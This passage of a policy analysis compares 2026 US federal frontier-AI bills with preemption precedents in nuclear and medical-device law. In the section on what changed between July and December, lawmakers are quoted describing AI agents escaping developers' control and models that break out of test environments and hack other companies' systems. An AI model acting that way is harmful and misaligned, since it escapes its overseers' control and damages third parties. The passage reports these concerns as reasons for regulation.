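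The three-year limit partly answers that. If Congress had passed the draft in January 2027, states would have regained their powers in January 2030 unless Congress extended the freeze. "Indefinitely" is therefore accurate only if Congress extends the freeze or the important decisions come before it ends. The second condition is quite plausible for frontier AI, and Bullock himself wrote that AI might have extremely serious national security implications within two years.

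But short timelines also strengthen the argument for passing the bill. Bullock argued that only the federal government could carry out the serious regulation that might become necessary, and that it would need years to build the expertise. Anyone who accepts this should worry a lot about delay and expect less from the state laws that the freeze would have prevented. This view is compatible with his judgement that the bill was net-negative, because state laws can still impose useful duties and push Congress to act even if no state could run the whole system. But it does make that judgement a close one, and someone who put more weight on federal capacity could reasonably have supported the draft.

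Bullock wrote that it would be "a very reasonable compromise" to replace state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting with robust federal rules on the same subjects. He called this one-to-one preemption, and it is a helpful standard for judging the bills that followed.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the discussion draft, with the same four co-sponsors. The sponsors dropped most of the draft but kept its frontier safety rules. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees.

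They had also greatly narrowed the preemption. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, rules on how companies deploy and use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' own purchasing rules.

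According to the summary, the clause was aimed at statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The sponsors therefore evidently meant to displace at least the core of all three, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws were safe.

These are the same three subjects that Anthropic's draft took from the states. States would therefore have lost roughly the same powers under either text, apart from the power to suspend a model. The texts differ mainly in what the federal government would have done instead.

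### Evaluators who could lose their licence

The July bill would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with the power to write rules. The Under Secretary would have had to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and then review them every year.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require evaluators to have a licence. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with changes in the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate before granting the licence.

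The rules on revoking a licence would have done the most to stop evaluators from competing on leniency. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. A lenient evaluator might still win customers for a year or two, but one serious failure could put it out of business. The Under Secretary could also revoke a licence if the evaluator's methods became obsolete.

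Protection was "acceptable" if it ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because people disagree widely about both the benefits and the risks. An evaluator who expected a model to speed up medical research could accept a risk that another would find intolerable. But the government could have made the standard more precise by rule.

The size of the company determined its duties:

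| Developer under the July bill | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Published safety framework and annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Ongoing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

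The July bill's spending test would have closed a gap in state law. A laboratory that earns $30 million a year and spends $1 billion a year on AI is too small for the heavier duties in California, New York or Illinois, but it would have counted as large under the bill. Fines could also have been higher, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that ignored its framework for 30 days could have owed $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

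States would have kept a part in enforcement. A state attorney general could have opted in to receive companies' reports and to sue for the federal penalties. California, for example, would have lost the power to write its own rules on these subjects but could still have sued a developer for breaking the federal ones.

### Stopping a model without asking a judge

The July bill would have let the Commerce Secretary order the suspension of a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, described the bill as still mainly about visibility, but now with "a big stick attached".

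In the earlier example of a model that helps with a biological weapon, Commerce received the evaluator's warning on 4 March 2027 and a judge suspended the model on 18 March. Under the July bill, the Secretary could have issued a provisional order on 4 March if the danger was too imminent to give the developer notice first. That order would have lasted until 18 April. A final order made on 18 April would have lasted until 17 July, and the Secretary could have renewed it after making a fresh finding. The developer could have demanded a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and then gone to the federal court in Washington.

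This is close to the arrangement Mowshowitz wanted, in which suspension comes before the argument. Violating an order would have cost up to $10 million a day.

The July bill shared one feature with Anthropic's draft that critics disliked. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill's procedure was the only way for "any federal actor" to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An unwilling Secretary could therefore have kept other federal agencies from acting on that ground. But this limit applied only to federal bodies.

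### Was the July exchange good enough?

The July bill was a clearly better exchange than Anthropic's draft on most points, but not all. Anthropic's draft protected whistleblowers and covered models trained with as little as a tenth of the computing power that the July bill required for coverage. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the July bill for giving whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations.

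Anthropic's draft would also have required outside evaluations of more companies. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue and $2 billion in annual AI spending would have faced them every 180 days. The July bill would have put the same developer in its middle tier, where an auditor checks once a year whether the company follows its own framework. The bill's audit provisions used much the same vague wording about competence and accepted practice that Bullock had thought inadequate in Illinois.

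Safety advocates mostly welcomed the bill. In comments collected by Rep. Lori Trahan's office and archived by Capitol Releases, Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better" than the June draft, though he wrote that important issues remained. Nat Purser of AVERI praised the narrower preemption and the auditing rules. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June preemption, endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed it, according to a release from her office. ARI still objected that the bill would preempt state safeguards.

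The bill comes close to passing Bullock's one-to-one test. Its preemption covered the same subjects as the federal rules, and those rules were stronger than the state laws in force. However, two things count against it.

The sponsors' summary mentions no expiry date, whereas the June freeze would have ended after three years. Narrower preemption with no end date is probably still better for the states than a broad freeze that Congress might renew. But it makes the quality of federal rules matter more, because states could not step in if Commerce wrote weak ones. Bullock raised this problem in June, noting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Depending on whether the Secretary was sympathetic or indifferent, the July bill could have ended up far stronger than any state law or only a little stronger on paper.

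The Under Secretary also could have raised, but not lowered, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds. This limit is strange because training methods are becoming more efficient. If developers learned to build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. Anthropic's lower threshold would have left more room for such gains in efficiency.

### The three bills of December 2026

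By early December, the leading proposals no longer included preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a change the article called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

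The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the July version, it relies on independent evaluators. The main change for states is that they could keep and strengthen their own frontier laws. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the evaluations. Anthropic's draft did not require approval. The Act also addresses the problem with Amodei's argument about making agencies explain themselves, because the regulator would have to decide on every covered model, including the ones it allowed.

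The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November and the discussion draft on 2 December. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before their release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties.

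It is also the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The leaked draft also had provisions on automated research, but as its readers described them, they would not have let any official set such a limit.

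The bill's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The delay is less harmful because the bill does not preempt state law. California, New York and Illinois could enforce their laws in the meantime, and Massachusetts could add its own. If the bill had preempted state law on the day it passed, the country could have gone 18 months with few enforceable rules on frontier safety.

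None of the three bills is strictly an exchange, because the states would surrender almost nothing. The bills are better for safety advocates than the leaked draft, but they offer much less to legislators and companies that want relief from state regulation. Hashim and colleagues acknowledged that one Republican supporter does not guarantee passage. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires, so the sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress. The July bill might have been easier to pass because it gave something to both sides.

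### What changed between July and December

On 16 September, before the October leak, ARI (2026) published a letter in which a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards, mandatory independent audits, and a strong federal minimum that states could exceed. The coalition warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Critics made almost exactly the same objection to Anthropic's draft a month later.

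Encode and Public Knowledge both signed the letter. Encode had welcomed the July bill as a step in the right direction, and Public Knowledge had endorsed it. Both had therefore been willing to work with a bill that did not let states exceed federal rules on its three subjects. They may have seen the July bill as the best available and the letter as a statement of what they preferred.

The letter cited the summer's AI incidents and several whistleblower accounts as reasons to act. Three days earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had also cited developers losing control of AI agents, and supported independent monitors inside AI companies. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act gave similar reasons. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained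 about models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer pointed to recent incidents and expert warnings.

The elections on 3 November probably mattered too, mostly for Trahan's bill. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to Bullock, and Trahan had accepted it as part of a compromise. His office had promoted the July bill partly as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. In July Trahan was in the minority party and needed a Republican partner to advance a bill. Her party will control the House from January, so she loses less by writing one without him. No source gives this as her reason, but it would explain why the preemption clause and Obernolte's sponsorship disappeared together.

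The elections explain the SAFE AI Act less well. Its sponsors published their outline only 16 days after the vote and had probably started work on it before then. They also had a Republican, Maloy, who wanted states to keep their powers and praised the bill in a statement because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Preemption had divided Republicans since 2025, and Maloy could support a federal floor without giving up conservative principles about states' rights.

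No sponsor or commentator appears to have attributed the change to the October dispute. The SAFE AI sponsors don't mention the dispute in their November statement. Hashim and colleagues describe the change without attributing it to the leak, although Hashim had written one of the harshest articles about Anthropic's draft.

The dispute could still have had some influence. In mid-September senators were discussing a bill that would override state AI laws, and by December the three leading proposals would all leave stronger state laws in force. The leak and the elections both happened between those dates, so the timing fits either explanation. But the incidents, the September letter and the elections are enough to explain the change without the dispute.

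The dates show that Anthropic was not leading this part of the debate. Advocates told the Senate in September that federal law should be a floor, and Jacobs called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" on 19 November. A bipartisan group in the House had already adopted that position when Amodei wrote on 30 November that federal law should be primarily a floor.

### The leaked draft beside the other bills

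| Text | Evaluator standards | Rulemaking power | Who can block a model | Effect on state law | Expiry of the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Registration and self-certification; Commerce cannot set standards | None over evaluator standards or what counts as a safe model | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Displaces rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | None in published accounts |
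| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | CAISI licenses auditors and sets minimum requirements | Broad, for CAISI and Commerce | No such power among the main safety provisions Bullock lists | Displaces laws "specifically regulating" AI development | After three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce licenses evaluators and can revoke licences | Under Secretary, on frameworks, evaluators and thresholds | Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | Displaces rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | None in the sponsors' summary |
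| Revised FRONTIER Act, December 2026 | Independent evaluators under a new Commerce regulator | New regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | The federal government | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Not applicable |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Independent evaluators under a new Commerce regulator | New regulator runs a licensing system | The federal government, by refusing approval before release | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Not applicable |
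| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators work inside companies | Government sets safety standards; CAISI can limit the pace of development | Commerce Secretary | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Not applicable |

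## What earlier federal overrides of state safety law show

Cimino's two precedents for preemption were the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules for high-risk medical devices. In both cases, Congress overrode state safety law, but a federal agency has to approve the product before anyone can use it. Anthropic's draft contained no such requirement. Congress took a different approach to vehicle emissions, where it lets California set stricter standards than the rest of the country.

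### Nuclear power

Nuclear technology was a federal monopoly until 1954, when Congress let private companies build and run reactors under federal licences. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had sole authority to license the possession and use of nuclear materials. In 1959 Congress allowed the Commission to hand some authority over less dangerous materials to states with compatible programmes, but kept the construction and operation of reactors under federal control. The Commission had advised that the technical questions were too complex for any state to handle in the foreseeable future.

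In 1976, California halted new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two utilities sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983). The Court held that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from limited powers Congress had expressly given the states. A state moratorium based on safety would therefore have been invalid.

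But California won because it argued that its moratorium had an economic purpose. Without a disposal method, a utility might have to shut down a reactor when its storage pools filled up, and nobody could estimate the cost of disposal. Congress had left states their traditional power to decide whether a power plant was needed and worth building. The Court accepted California's stated purpose and declined to look for a hidden one, partly because the state could have stopped nuclear construction anyway by rejecting each plant on economic grounds.

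States therefore lost the power to judge a reactor's safety but could still block its construction in practice. They would have had no comparable power over a frontier model. If Hashim read the leaked draft correctly, a state could not have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk. It could have given a different reason, as California did, but California was relying on a long-standing power to license power plants, and states have no tradition of licensing AI models. A state could refuse permission for a data centre because of its electricity demand, but the developer could train the model elsewhere and offer it to the state's residents online.

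People injured by nuclear materials also kept their right to sue. In November 1974, plutonium from an Oklahoma fuel plant contaminated Karen Silkwood, who worked there as a laboratory analyst, and her apartment. She died days later in an unrelated car accident, and her father sued the operator, Kerr-McGee, under state law. A jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that punitive damages are meant to change a company's behaviour, so a state that awards them is regulating nuclear safety.

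The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984). The majority found that Congress had always assumed state suits would be available. When companies feared in 1957 that such suits would bankrupt them, Congress created an insurance scheme and limited liability, but left state negligence law in place. The majority admitted that exclusive federal regulation and state damages were in tension, but thought Congress had chosen to tolerate it. In dissent, Justice Blackmun objected that Congress had excluded the states because they lacked technical expertise, yet the Court was letting a jury punish a company for failing to meet the jury's own idea of adequate safety.

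In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court also allowed a nuclear laboratory technician to sue her employer under state law. It reasoned that the state law was not motivated by safety concerns and did not affect nuclear safety decisions directly enough to be preempted.

### Medical devices

Medical devices are a closer match for frontier AI because states regulated them first. California passed a law in 1970 requiring approval of devices before sale, and by 1976, 13 state statutes covered devices. Meanwhile, doctors had linked the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device used by about 2.2 million American women, to serious infections and deaths, causing a national scandal.

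Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. They forbid states to impose safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants an exemption. In return, the law set up a national approval system for the riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application. It approves a device only if it finds reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and it must withdraw approval if it later decides otherwise.

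This is close to the one-to-one preemption that Bullock recommended for AI, because Congress replaced California's approval system with a federal one. But most new high-risk devices avoided full approval. A manufacturer could instead show that its device was "substantially equivalent" to one that was exempt from approval, often because it was already on sale in 1976. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices of all kinds this way and fully approved 32.

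The difference between the two routes decided whether patients could sue. Lora Lohr sued in Florida after her pacemaker failed, and the U.S. Supreme Court let her claims proceed in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). The pacemaker had reached the market through the equivalence route, so the FDA had compared it with older devices but had never formally reviewed whether it was safe. The federal rules on manufacturing and labelling applied to almost all devices, which made them too general to displace Florida's negligence law.

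In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the limit on its label. The FDA had fully approved the catheter two years earlier. The U.S. Supreme Court held 8–1 that federal law barred claims that the catheter's design, labelling or manufacture violated New York common law. Justice Scalia reasoned that the FDA weighs the patients a device helps against those it harms, while a jury sees only the person it harmed. States can still allow suits over violations of the federal rules, but that doesn't help a patient injured by a dangerous device that met them all.

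Justice Ginsburg dissented because she thought Congress had passed the 1976 law to give patients more protection, not to take away their right to sue. Justice Stevens agreed with her about the history but voted with the majority because he thought the text covered "territory not actually envisioned by its authors". Anthropic's explanation was that its preemption clause was imprecise, but if Congress had enacted the clause, courts could have applied the broad wording, as Stevens did, whatever the drafters had intended.

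### California's car standards

The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but the Environmental Protection Agency can grant California a waiver, and other states can then adopt California's standards. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules, while a large state can still experiment. A similar arrangement for AI could address much of the complaint about fifty different rulebooks without leaving all the rules to Congress.

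The waivers have proved vulnerable. In 2025 Congress rescinded California's authority to ban petrol cars after 2035, and the state's legal challenge was still pending in September 2026, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including one it had granted in 2009, under the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate cancel an agency's rule by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs.

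On 2 September a federal judge, Beryl Howell, issued a preliminary injunction that blocked this attempt and ordered the EPA to do what it could to restore the earlier position. The dispute is about whether a waiver is a rule. Mindock (2026), in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*, explains that the Congressional Review Act generally covers rules but not orders in individual cases, and reports that Howell thought California was likely to win. She has not made a final decision.

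States' power to exceed the federal minimum is therefore less secure when it depends on a federal waiver than when the statute gives it to every state. Congress would have to amend the statute to remove that power, which would normally require 60 votes in the Senate. If Congress follows Amodei's later advice and makes federal AI law mainly a floor, it would do better to write that into the statute than to let the Commerce Department decide which states may go further.

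### What the draft lacked

The nuclear and device laws let a federal agency block a dangerous product from entering the market and tighten its own requirements without waiting for Congress. According to Hashim, the leaked draft gave Commerce neither power over frontier models.

| Federal scheme | Federal decision before use | Can the agency tighten safety standards? | State safety rules | State injury suits |
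|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | NRC license | Yes | Displaced, with limited exceptions | Allowed |
| Fully approved devices | FDA finds the device reasonably safe and effective | Yes | Displaced if they differ from or add to federal rules, unless the FDA exempts them | Mostly barred, except over violations of federal rules |
| Devices cleared as equivalent | FDA compares the device with an older one | Yes | Displaced only where specific federal requirements exist | Allowed in *Lohr* |
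| Leaked AI draft | None | No | Displaced on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Allowed, according to Cimino |

Under an FDA regulation that the Court relied on in *Lohr*, federal law displaces a state requirement only when the FDA has set a specific counterpart or another requirement specific to the device. If Illinois had required anyone who evaluates a frontier model to have five years' experience in computer security, a similar rule for AI would have let the state keep that requirement until Commerce wrote its own. Under the leaked draft, Illinois would have lost it immediately, although Commerce had no power to write a replacement.

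The draft's private evaluators would have examined models, but developers could have paid them, so they were not a substitute for FDA reviewers, who work for the government and whom manufacturers cannot choose.

Anthropic's strongest reply is that Cimino cited these laws only to show that preemption is common, which it is. He also argued that preemption for AI should be narrower. But these laws gave the public much more in return than the draft would, so they do little to show whether the draft offered a fair exchange.

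### Suits for damages

The draft compares much better on liability. In the statement Mowshowitz reproduced, Cimino wrote that the draft preserved state common law and that its threshold for blocking a model "does not absolve companies of liability". So the hacked hospital in the earlier example could have sued the developer. If Congress had copied the device law and Commerce had approved the model, the hospital would probably have lost unless the developer had broken a federal rule.

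In its treatment of injury claims, the draft resembled *Silkwood* more than *Riegel*, and it was more generous to injured people than one of the two laws Cimino named. A less generous rule would have been hard to justify. The Court barred Riegel's claims because a federal agency had already judged the catheter's safety, and under the draft no agency would have judged a model's safety.

The scope of the preserved right to sue was still partly uncertain. Silkwood's punitive damages rested on an Oklahoma statute, so a clause that saved only "common law" might have let AI developers contest similar awards. If, as Cimino said, the draft resolved ambiguity in the states' favour, that would have helped the injured person.

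A right to sue is also worth little if the company cannot pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 let the government require up to $60 million of private insurance for each nuclear plant and provided another $500 million in federal money. In exchange, it capped liability for one accident at $560 million. Published descriptions of Anthropic's draft mention no similar fund. The draft dealt with disasters that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, which a smaller developer might be unable to cover.

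### Where the comparison breaks down

In some ways the comparison is too hard on Anthropic. Congress took almost all regulation of nuclear safety away from the states, while the draft displaced state law on only a few subjects. A catheter is also much easier to approve than a frontier model. It does one job, and its manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to change the design in ways that affect safety. A general-purpose model does thousands of jobs, developers modify it often, and there is no accepted test for whether it is safe. If Congress required approval too early, officials might approve models on weak evidence, and those approvals would be especially harmful if they also barred lawsuits.

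This is a good reason for the draft not to require approval, but a poor reason to deny Commerce the power to set standards. In 1976 Congress let many high-risk medical devices stay on the market until the FDA wrote a regulation requiring approval for them. The FDA could start with light rules for these devices and tighten them later. Commerce could have done the same for AI evaluators as testing improved.

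In other ways, the comparison understates the draft's risk. At the time of the California case, a nuclear plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and build, so Congress had time to correct a mistake before many new plants opened. AI developers release new frontier models several times a year. A federal rule that only Congress can change is therefore riskier for AI than it would have been for reactors, and even the reactor law let an agency change the rules.

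An agency with broad powers can also be too lenient. In 1977 the NRC refused to stop licensing reactors even though nobody had built a permanent site for their waste. The FDA once said that its approval and state liability gave patients separate layers of protection, but by the time of *Riegel* it supported the manufacturer. States that give up their own rules in exchange for federal ones depend on how future federal officials use their powers.

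Congress can create a licensing system without asking states to make that bet. Schiff's MONITOR Act would create one and leave stronger state laws in place.
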